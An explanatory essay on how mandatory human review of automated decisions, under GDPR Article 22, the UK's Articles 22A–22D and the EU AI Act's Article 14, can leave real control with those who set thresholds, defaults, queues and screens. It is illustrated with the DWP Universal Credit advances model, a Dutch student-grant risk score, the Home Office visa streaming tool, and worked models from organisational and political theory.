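# How mandatory human review of automated decisions can shift control to defaults and thresholds

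## What do human review rules require, and what happens before a reviewer sees a case?

Public agencies, banks, employers and hospitals use software to score, sort and decide cases about people. Many laws allow this only under a human review mandate, which requires that a person review, approve or be able to change the automated decision. This reviewer may be a benefits official, a judge, a doctor or a manager. Ben Green of the University of Michigan writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that governments adopt such mandates hoping to combine the consistency of an algorithm with the judgment of someone who can look at the individual.

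By the time a reviewer opens a file, other people have decided which data to use, what score counts as high, what order cases arrive in, what the screen shows and what happens if nobody acts. The easiest way to see where these upstream choices occur is to follow one claim for money.

### One benefit claim, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment can ask for an advance of up to the estimated amount of that payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine learning model to check requests for fraud before it pays. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes most of the steps.

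The Universal Credit system passes the details the claimant enters to the model in real time. DWP chose which characteristics of a claim the model uses. It also trained the model on the outcomes of earlier advances, so the model looks for patterns based on earlier findings of fraud, whether or not those findings were right.

**Risk score.** The model's output is a probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP withholds the architecture and the datasets under the Freedom of Information Act, but a much simpler score from the Netherlands is public. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reproduces the formula behind a risk profile for student grants:

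risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education, R₂ on the student's age and distance from their parents' home, and R₃ on current age. Suppose R₂ and R₃ add up to 70 for two students. The one in higher professional education, where R₁ is 1.0, scores 70, which is "high risk". The one at the lowest levels of vocational education, where R₁ is 1.2, scores 84, which is "very high risk" because that category starts at 80. Whoever wrote the formula chose the 1.2 and the 80, and both have already affected the student's risk category by the time an official opens the file.

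The **threshold** is the score at which a case gets different treatment. DWP's model labels each request as high risk or not, and DWP staff review the claimants who score above the threshold, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service owns the model, so it or its managers presumably choose the threshold. DWP does not publish the number.

Any threshold produces false positives, which are honest requests that score above it, and false negatives, which are fraudulent requests that score below it. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but holds up more honest people. Unless the scores separate honest from fraudulent requests perfectly, somebody has to decide how many honest claimants it is worth holding up to stop one fraud. The errors are also hard to count. In its fairness assessment of July 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025),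 DWP treats a referral as correct when the human decision-maker refuses payment. This measures the model's accuracy against reviewers' decisions, which can also be wrong.

Requests above the threshold go to a DWP employee. The department mixes in a randomly chosen control group, partly so that reviewers don't assume every case is suspect. The size of a queue also depends on how many cases staff can handle, which managers can settle in advance. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a framework in which a fraud manager determines, before deployment, the score bands where software may approve or block cases on its own and how much work is left for people. Checking a case that the software would have handled alone adds evidence about whether the automation is safe, but it also uses review capacity.

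DWP sorts incoming messages in a similar way. Its *Urgent Journal Messages* tool searches claimants' messages for certain words and phrases, weights them, and flags a message as urgent if the total passes "the chosen threshold". Data scientists and developers maintain the tool. Staff who answer the messages can add their own flags, which help retrain it.

A person always decides on the requests that the model flags, but DWP also refers to advances that go through automatically, without entering the review queue. For these, the default (the outcome if no reviewer acts) is payment, so they are not covered by what DWP describes as its ultimate safeguard, that "there is always a human intervention and decision".

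DWP shows the employee no risk rating and does not reveal that a model generated the referral. By contrast, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a model's prediction when they decide which families to investigate, and some American judges see a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts rearrest. A screen can also show a recommendation, and a reviewer who chooses a different outcome overrides it. DWP designed its screen to give the employee no recommendation to override.

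In the review and signature step, the employee looks at "all available and relevant information" and approves or declines the advance. The employee controls this step but can use only the information the department makes available.

A claimant who is refused an advance can appeal through the standard route. DWP has no separate process for cases that came from the model. The claimant can also ask for another advance, and the refusal does not stop the underlying Universal Credit claim. An appeal happens only if the claimant starts one, and it challenges the employee's decision on the payment.

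### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known human review mandate is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), adapting an analysis by the legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave, lists four conditions that must all be met for the article to apply: there is a decision, it rests solely on the processing, the processing is automated, and the effect is legal or similarly significant. A recital of the regulation, reproduced in *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), gives the examples of online recruitment with no human intervention and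 automatic refusal of online credit.

Three exceptions follow. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and also lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that an organisation then needs either express consent or a substantial public interest.

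Article 22 is worded as a right, but nobody has to invoke it for it to apply. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which advises on how to read the regulation, treats it as a prohibition that binds organisations from the start, as Mireille Hildebrandt notes in her 2022 review of the scholarship for Jotwell.

A person can therefore enter the process at two points. In the excepted cases, someone reconsiders the automated decision after it is made, and only if the affected person asks. In all other cases, the organisation can involve a person before the decision, so that it is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. Much automated decision-making in practice supplements human judgment, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) concludes that such systems "appear to escape the prohibition". A pipeline like DWP's in an EU country would rely on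 its employee's involvement to stay outside Article 22.

European regulators saw early on that an organisation might hire someone to click "approve". The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, addressed this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Commenting on the draft, the campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed a line saying that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". According to the law firm Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight has to be meaningful and not a token gesture, and it should come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data.

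The UK now words the rule differently, which matters for the DWP example. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK version of the regulation. Under the new text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

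This leaves open which event in a long process is the decision. It could be the employee's refusal of the advance, or the moment when the score crossed the threshold and the request left the automatic route. In their 2021 article *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale list this question among five complications of multi-stage processes. Courts have begun to answer it, and a pending EU proposal, on which the EDPB gave a joint opinion in February 2026, also concerns automated decisions.

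### Forty-one policies, three types of rule

Many policies besides Article 22 address human oversight of algorithms. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, read the academic literature and news coverage, and gathered vendor and agency documents on two controversial types of American tool, criminal justice risk assessments and the Allegheny County child welfare model. He found 41 documents that give an official mandate or guidance on human oversight of public sector algorithms. He then coded them inductively, drawing his categories from the documents instead of fixing them beforehand, and looked for the principle that each one stressed most.

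| What the rule stresses | Documents | Kinds of document | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 laws and bills | GDPR Article 22 |
| Human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 guidance documents, 10 on the American tools | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 guidance documents | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

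So 20 of the 41 restrict only "solely" automated decisions. They are not 20 independent choices by 20 legislatures, however. Eleven of them are the GDPR itself, the parallel EU directive for law enforcement, and the national laws of eight member states and the United Kingdom. The other nine come from further afield, among them Brazil, Kenya and Québec, and some of these prohibit nothing and only attach protections to a solely automated decision. Green also reports that 12 of the policies in this group give people a right to human intervention after the fact. (He gives the total there as 19, not 20, and does not explain the difference.)

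The documents on discretion emphasize the reviewer's freedom to disagree. The Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision wherever the likely impact is high. Allegheny County stresses that its supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions". Ten of these 14 documents concern the American tools that Green chose because they were controversial, so the size of the group is weak evidence of how often lawmakers worldwide choose this wording.

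The remaining seven accept that a person can be present and add nothing. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green extracts three components from them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. These requirements can conflict. DWP hides the score from its employee, which should help the employee judge independently, but an employee who does not know that a model sent the case can hardly understand or question that model. Green would rather make agencies publicly justify using an algorithm before they adopt it.

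### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses human oversight through system design. It places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to July 2026, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

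As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so that they can spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

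For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the law treats a second check as disproportionate.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when other evidence speaks against it. The AI Act names this bias, which is unusual for a statute, but places only a limited duty on providers. They must supply the system to the deployer in a form that lets people "remain aware" of the tendency, and a reviewer can be aware of a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the focus on providers for dealing inadequately with design and context as causes of the bias. There is also no agreed test of successful oversight yet. According to *How to Test for Compliance with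 Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it remains difficult to define when oversight is truly "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

Article 14 requires more than a reviewer's signature on each file, since monitoring for anomalies and stopping the system both concern the system as a whole. Its wording on interface tools also covers the reviewer's screen. It does not mention thresholds or the order in which cases arrive.

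These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as the lifts and toys mentioned in SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission said it wanted technical standards to be ready first.

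### The claim under test

The claim is that a human review mandate can leave real control with the people who make the upstream choices. A reviewer may have full legal power to reverse any decision that reaches them, but no say over which cases arrive, in what order, what the screen shows, or what happens if nobody acts. If the claim is right, whoever sets those things largely determines the pattern of outcomes across thousands of cases, while the reviewer's signature makes each one count in law as a human decision. Binns and Veale raise a similar legal concern, that automation upstream may "foreclose downstream outcomes despite human input". A stronger version of the claim is that the mandate itself moves control, because an organisation with a reviewer in place can satisfy the law without opening its threshold or default to inspection. Either version could be false, since reviewers might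 catch the errors that matter, or changing a threshold or default might barely change outcomes.

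## Why might the person who signs not be the person who decides?

A reviewer can sign a decision that someone else has in effect already made, and this can happen in three ways. Writers on human review often treat them as one, but each could happen without the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

- Constraint: upstream choices limit what a reviewer can do. A DWP employee who judges every referred advance perfectly still cannot stop a fraudulent request that scored below the threshold.
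- Deference: reviewers go along with what the screen shows them. Here the reviewer could choose differently and doesn't.
- Displacement: the review rule itself causes control to move. An agency might automate a decision that it would otherwise have left to officials, because the law accepts a signature as a sufficient safeguard.

An agency could test for constraint by changing a threshold, keeping the same reviewers, and measuring how much the outcomes change. A researcher could test for deference by showing people identical cases with different recommendations. Displacement is harder to test because it depends on what would have happened without the rule. The rule gives reviewers some control if the agency would otherwise have automated the decision entirely, but it may have reduced officials' control if they would otherwise have kept deciding by hand.

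Most of the relevant theory is older than machine learning, and most of it concerns constraint and deference.

### Premises and agendas

Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) treats an organisation as a network of decisions. A decision premise is a fact or value that a decision-maker takes as given. For a benefits official, "this claimant has probably lied" is a factual premise, and "refusing an honest person is worse than paying a dishonest one" is a value premise. Whoever supplies the premises can shape the conclusion without ordering it. In the book, Simon writes of "influencing" staff rather than "directing" them, because giving orders is only one of several ways administrators affect what staff decide. He wants a description of an organisation to set out, for each person, "what decisions that person makes, and the influences to which he is subject" (quoted in *Herbert Simon's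 theories of organizations*, 2019).

Human review mandates deal mainly with who makes the decision, and much less with what influences it. An official who opens an investigation because the Dutch student was labelled "very high risk" may reason faultlessly from that label, yet have had no say in the formula that produced it. DWP uses a random control group to try to weaken this kind of influence.

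The sociologist Charles Perrow called control that works through premises "unobtrusive control." An employee can see an order and object to it or refuse it, but has to notice a premise before objecting to it.

In two articles from 1962 and 1963, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised political scientists who looked for power only by watching who won open decisions. They argued that some people have power because they can keep a matter from coming up for decision at all, which they called nondecision-making. If an agency lets a reviewer dispute whether a student cheated but provides no occasion to dispute whether 80 is the right cut-off, the cut-off stays where it is and nobody has to defend it.

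Geoffrey Debnam objected that the concept confuses issues that someone covertly suppresses with issues that existing arrangements keep out without anyone trying. *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) is a reply to him. His distinction also matters for thresholds, because a threshold may go undiscussed either because someone keeps it secret or just because it is old.

### How Dutch officials came to press a button

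*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how an agency can gradually reach this position. Officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had wide discretion and did not always use it well. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

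The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the agency had to define categories for the printed decisions, then a standard assessment, then a fixed set of data to collect. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer-generated proposal. They were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. After that, a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

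Bovens and Zouridis call the original organisation a street-level bureaucracy, after the officials who deal directly with the public. In a screen-level bureaucracy, people take some part in individual cases, but software guides the work. In a system-level bureaucracy, people take no part in routine cases, and the system designers form the core of the organisation. By this definition, an agency that has a person sign each decision is a screen-level bureaucracy, however much its system designers control.

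According to Bovens and Zouridis, the discretion that officials lose passes to designers, legal staff and IT experts, who have to decide which definitions to use, what a vague term in a statute means and which systems to link. When the designers of the student grant system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, they chose one interpretation of the law, and an administrative court later rejected it.

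A footnote in the same article is more critical of human review than anything in the main text. It cites research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found most errors where an expert system gave officials only partial support and they relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may therefore be "the third-best option", behind both full automation and the old street-level office. Their remark is tentative and based on one piece of research, but it shows why adding a person to an automated process need not improve it.

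The Dutch history gives little support to the claim that mandatory review shifts control. Control moved because applications multiplied and because automating each step required more standard rules. Bovens and Zouridis attribute none of this to a review requirement. The officials' approval was left over from the older arrangement after the computer had taken over the assessment.

In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found that software now also determines which cases reach staff. A computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case involved another country and the database lacked the information needed.

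There is also evidence that front-line officials keep some control. Inspectors act strategically to protect their discretion, and a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar found that computerisation had hidden operational discretion without removing it. Officials can, for instance, adjust what they enter to get the result they want. Staff who are recorded as accepting almost every computed outcome may therefore have steered the computation beforehand.

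Managers above the reviewer may also sign off on decisions that other people make in practice. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of software developers proposes changes and managers approve them. The developers have no formal authority to decide, but Zouridis and colleagues conclude that they steer much of the development in practice.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a proposer can get from someone who has full power to refuse. They studied local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. The officials, whom they call the agenda setter, want to spend as much as possible. If the voters refuse, spending goes to a fallback level set by law.

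A single reviewer can be in the same position as the voters. Suppose an agency is recovering an overpaid benefit and must set the monthly deduction. The reviewer thinks £50 is right and judges other amounts only by how far they are from £50. If the reviewer refuses the agency's proposal, the deduction will be £20. That is £30 below the reviewer's ideal, so the reviewer will accept a deduction as high as £80, which is £30 above it. An agency that wants its money back quickly proposes £80, and the reviewer signs.

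With a fallback of 45, refusing costs the reviewer only 5, and the limit falls to 55. For any fallback below 50, the rule is:

highest acceptable proposal = 50 + (50 − fallback)

The reviewer has the same opinions and the same legal powers in both cases, but the agency gets 25 less. (Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has one favourite level and likes other levels less as they move away from it on either side. This is enough to show that a worse fallback never lowers the limit. The exact figures of 80 and 55 also need the assumption that errors in both directions are equally bad.)

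In a review system, the fallback is what happens if the reviewer refuses the proposal, so it can differ from the default. After a refusal, the claimant might be left without money while the case goes back into a queue, or a colleague who has never seen the file might take it over.

Many reviewers can enter their own outcome instead of only refusing the proposed one. If replacing £80 with £50 took no effort, the proposer would lose its advantage. But an override often takes work, such as writing a justification, reassessing the whole file or persuading a supervisor. If the reviewer dislikes that work as much as a deduction that is wrong by £30, they will again accept anything up to £80. If they dislike it only as much as a £5 error, the limit is £55. The effort of an override therefore limits how far the proposer can go, as the fallback does when reviewers can only refuse, and the organisation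 that designs the screen often determines how much effort is needed. Romer and Rosenthal's setter had less power in this respect, because the law controlled the fallback.

Oregon's school referendums provide some evidence for this mechanism. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, it fell back to at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this safety net "sharply limited" district officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. The size of the effect may differ for benefits officials, who, unlike voters, have managers and caseloads to consider.

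Romer and Rosenthal also show that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them than if officials need approval for all of it. In the deduction example, if the agency can take 45 on its own authority and needs a signature only for more, refusal leaves 45, so the agency can get 55. If every deduction needs a signature, refusal leaves the agency with nothing, and the most it can get rises to 100. The stricter review rule moves the outcome further from what the reviewer wants.

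This can happen only if the reviewer regards recovering nothing as a very bad outcome and cannot send the proposal back to ask for a lower one. Still, this is a clear case where a review requirement alone could strengthen the proposer.

A good fallback may protect people less if the proposer can keep coming back. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a proposer who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the results of earlier votes. The proposer gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. This result is about legislatures, where the proposer faces many voters with different preferences. A lone reviewer who already has the outcome they want can keep refusing, so the result is more relevant to review panels than to a single official.

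The setter model fits decisions about amounts, such as deductions, hours of home care or the length of a sentence. It fits DWP's advances badly, because DWP recommends nothing and so has no inflated proposal for the employee to approve. DWP influences the outcome through the cases it refers and the information it provides.

### Formal and real authority

Unlike the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, reviewers often don't know exactly what they are deciding on. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) centres its model on this lack of knowledge. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate, but will not want to if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too far apart.

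A superior and a subordinate each try to find out what the available projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

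In this example, the reviewer is the superior, the team behind a recommendation is the proposer, and e is 0.9. A growing caseload cuts the reviewer's chance of understanding a case from 0.6 to 0.1.

| Reviewer's chance of being informed (E) | Reviewer decides | Proposer decides | Neither is informed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The proposer's share more than doubles, although the reviewer can still reverse any decision.

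In Aghion and Tirole's model, where nobody is lazy or biased, a superior puts less effort into gathering information when her subordinate is more reliable and shares more of her aims. By the same reasoning, a conscientious reviewer has grounds to check less as the software improves. This differs from automation bias, though the two can look identical in an agency's records.

Losing real authority does not always make decisions much worse. Let α be the share of the reviewer's best possible result that the proposer's favourite option delivers on average. Leaving out the cost of checking, the reviewer's expected result is E + (1 − E)eα. With α at 0.9, cutting E from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers this from 0.92 to 0.83. With α at 0.3, it falls from 0.71 to 0.34. The proposer gains the same amount of control in both cases, so whether the shift is harmful also depends on how far the designers' aims differ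 from the reviewer's.

Aghion and Tirole name several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including overload. A superior with too many activities to oversee "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". In their model, a firm does best with somewhat overloaded superiors, because subordinates work harder on their proposals when they expect fewer of them to be overruled. A legislature that imposes human review, however, presumably wants reviewers to overrule bad decisions. Urgency has a similar effect to overload, since a superior with little time checks briefly or not at all. A DWP employee faces this kind of pressure when a claimant asks for an advance because they cannot pay their bills.

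Even an uninformed reviewer can have some leverage. If one of the possible projects would do real damage, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces verifiable information that rules that project out. A reviewer could likewise refuse to sign until the file contains evidence against the worst error. This works only if the reviewer can check the evidence, and a reviewer can't check a bare risk score.

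Aghion and Tirole's model fits less well on rank, because their superior is the boss, while a reviewer usually works for the organisation that chose the software. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. On their view, management can withdraw an official's freedom to override the system unless a law prevents it.

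### If nobody planned the outcome

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal writes that his own model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The setter in the 1978 version knows what voters want and pushes the outcome as far as they will tolerate. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate also acts strategically, recommending the project that suits him best. A benefits agency may have nobody who behaves like this. Years ago, someone may have set the cut-off at 80 because it was a round number.

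Part of each model still holds when the proposer is not strategic. In the deduction example, a reviewer with a fallback of 20 accepts any proposal from 20 to 80. A strategic agency proposes 80, but the reviewer would also sign a careless agency's proposal of 72 or 31. With a fallback of 45, the reviewer accepts only proposals from 45 to 55. The fallback still determines how large an error can pass review, but without a strategic proposer there is no reason to expect the errors to lean in one direction.

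In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed subordinate admits that he knows nothing, and no project goes ahead. Scoring software normally produces a number for every case, even when it has no useful information. If an uninformed reviewer carelessly accepts whatever appears, the problem gets worse, because the recommendation stands unexamined with probability 1 − E, which is 0.4 in the first row of the table and 0.9 in the second. These figures include the 4% and 9% of cases in which neither the reviewer nor the software has any useful information.

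Simon's premises can shape a decision without anyone intending it, since an official may rely on a label that is misleading only by accident. In Bovens and Zouridis's account, politicians and administrators approved the rule changes and the investments in computers that moved control from officials to designers, but they never explicitly debated whether they wanted that result.

The claim that control passes to designers applies less easily to inherited rules. Zouridis and colleagues found the content of the decision rules "virtually untraceable" in the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems. The software had grown over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the administrative process around them. Such rules still determine outcomes, and reviewers still cannot change them, but the people who wrote them may have left, and their successors may not know what the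 rules are. A reviewer's lack of control therefore doesn't prove that someone else has control. To have it, a person must know what the threshold or default is and be able to change it.

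## How do thresholds and queues limit what a reviewer can correct?

Someone who can change a threshold needs a reason to choose one score over another. A model can estimate the probability that a benefit recipient has been overpaid. Deciding what probability justifies an investigation is a value judgement, because it depends on how bad it is to investigate someone who wasn't overpaid and how bad it is to miss someone who was.

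Let p be the probability that a recipient has a real overpayment. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the person alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when the first cost is no larger than the second, which rearranges to:

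flag if p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed overpayment costs £900 and a needless check costs £100 of staff time. The threshold for investigating is then a 100 / (100 + 900), or 10%, probability of overpayment. An official who also counts the harm a fraud inquiry does to an honest family might put the cost of a needless check at £600, which raises the threshold to 600 / (600 + 900), or 40%. Two officials can therefore agree on every recipient's probability of overpayment and still disagree about who should be investigated.

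The rule works only on probabilities. The Dutch student grant score of 84 is not a probability, so the agency would first have to find out what share of students with that score cheat.

Human review also affects the calculation, because a false positive costs much less if a reviewer catches it. Suppose the check costs £100 and a wrongful finding does another £1,000 of harm. If reviewers clear 70% of wrongly flagged people, the average false positive costs 100 + 0.3 × 1,000 = £400, and the threshold is about 31%. A manager who believes that reviewers clear 95% would put the cost at £150 and the threshold at about 14%. A manager who overestimates reviewers therefore sets the threshold too low and sends them more honest people to clear.

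### When staff numbers set the threshold

A manager may never write down how bad it is to flag a recipient wrongly or to miss one who should be flagged, because it is easier to start from how many cases the staff can check. If 25 reviewers can each handle 200 cases a year, the manager sorts recipients by score and sends the top 5,000 to review. The threshold is then the 5,000th person's score. If five reviewers leave, the threshold rises, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad either error is.

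Thresholds can depend on both the harm of needless intervention and the capacity to provide care. *Sequential Clinical Decision Making* (2021) describes a proposal by Kessler and colleagues for suicide prediction models. They derive thresholds from decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of acting against the harm of acting needlessly, and use them to triage patients in stages. Most patients in routine practice are negative cases, so the stages let clinics direct scarce and often intrusive care towards uncertain cases.

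In this invented example, an agency has 100,000 recipients, of whom 2,000 were overpaid. It can flag cases at threshold A or at a lower threshold, B. Its reviewers uphold every correct flag and clear 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People flagged | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Real overpayments among them | 800 | 1,100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,200 | 8,900 |
| Wrongly flagged people whom reviewers clear | 2,940 | 6,230 |
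| Wrongful findings | 1,260 | 2,670 |
| Real overpayments that reviewers never see | 1,200 | 900 |

Moving from A to B more than doubles the number of wrongful findings, even though the same reviewers apply the same standard. To bring that number back to 1,260, they would have to clear about 86% of the wrongly flagged people instead of 70%, while reading twice as many files.

Lowering the threshold finds 300 more overpayments but wrongly flags 4,700 more people, so only 6% of the extra cases are actual overpayments. By the cost rule, a 6% chance justifies flagging someone only if a missed overpayment is about 16 times as bad as a false positive. A manager who lowers the threshold because the team has doubled in size is acting as if that were true, perhaps without having considered it.

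The number of wrongful findings depends on the reviewers as well as the threshold, and better reviewers could greatly reduce it. If they cleared 90% of the wrongly flagged people at threshold B, there would be 890 wrongful findings, fewer than at threshold A with the original reviewers. But no improvement in reviewing would find the 900 overpayments below threshold B.

### Order, time and missing results

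Cases above the threshold still go into a queue. If the team reviews them all, the order affects only how long each person waits. If it doesn't, the people at the end may get a hurried review or none.

In the last quarter of 2018, British visa staff resolved 99% of "straightforward" non-settlement applications within the 15-day target, and 64% of the others, according to *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. Some of the gap must be due to harder cases. However, the target does not apply to applications that staff classify as non-straightforward, so an office under pressure has a reason to put more cases in that category. The inspectors suspected that this had happened in Sheffield in 2017. The office was struggling at the time, and it handled 80% of an unusually large number of non-straightforward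 settlement cases. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, replied that another review had found no evidence of it.

Agencies other than DWP also automate approvals and have people look only at the remaining cases. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated*, gives two examples from migration. Norway's immigration directorate automates positive decisions on family immigration and citizenship, and caseworkers assess everyone else. The rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, provide for automatic authorisation if a traveller's data produce no "hit" against databases, a watchlist or risk profiles. National officials decide the cases with a hit.

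When a system sends only flagged cases to reviewers, they can correct a wrongful suspicion but not a wrongful approval. Courts sometimes require this kind of one-sided check. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about automated analysis of phone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice required that a person re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against someone. *Should we ban automated decisions* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) quotes this part of the judgment.

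One-sided review protects people from a refusal that no human has considered, but it can still treat groups unequally. Suppose two nationalities each have 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 do not qualify (the numbers are again invented). The software flags 4,000 applicants from the first group and 1,000 from the second, and within each group it picks no better than chance. The flagged applicants include 200 unqualified people from the first group and 50 from the second. Reviewers who make no mistakes refuse exactly those people, so the refusal rate is 2% for the first nationality and 0.5% for the second, although the same share of each did not qualify.

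If the agency trains its next model on these results and treats every unreviewed approval as correct, the first nationality will look four times as risky as the second. The agency can avoid this mistake by counting refusals per reviewed case, which gives 5% for both groups. But that works only because the flags were random. Agencies normally flag the cases that look worst, so the reviewed cases are a poor guide to the rest.

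Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when a human decision leaves the true outcome of some cases unknown. Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, give the example of a disease that doctors can confirm only in the patients they choose to test. Their model handles several such decisions in a row, as when an emergency department sends some patients home and a hospital later moves some of the others to intensive care.

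An agency can fill part of the gap by reviewing people at random, as DWP does with its control group, but this takes a lot of staff time. In the overpayment example, 95,000 people fall below threshold A, and 1,200 of them have a real overpayment. Checking 1,000 people from this group at random would use a fifth of the reviewers' annual capacity and find about 13 overpayments. An estimate based on 13 cases could easily be wrong by half.

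### The visa streaming tool

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office sorted visa applications with software it called the streaming tool. The immigration law site EIN reports that the tool rated each application red (high risk), amber (medium risk) or green (low risk). An official then examined and decided each application.

The Home Office described the tool's inputs in its *Network consolidation ICIBI formal response*. Ministers authorised one of them, a list of nationalities to which officials could lawfully apply extra scrutiny. The tool combined this list with risk data from the department's Immigration Intelligence unit and with local criteria based on the unit's research. Managers recorded the local risks in a log, which a regional operations manager signed off. So ministers, intelligence staff and managers had all made choices affecting an application before the official opened it.

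The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with the legal non-profit Foxglove. They argued that it was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review*, 2020). The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (quoted in Palmiotto).

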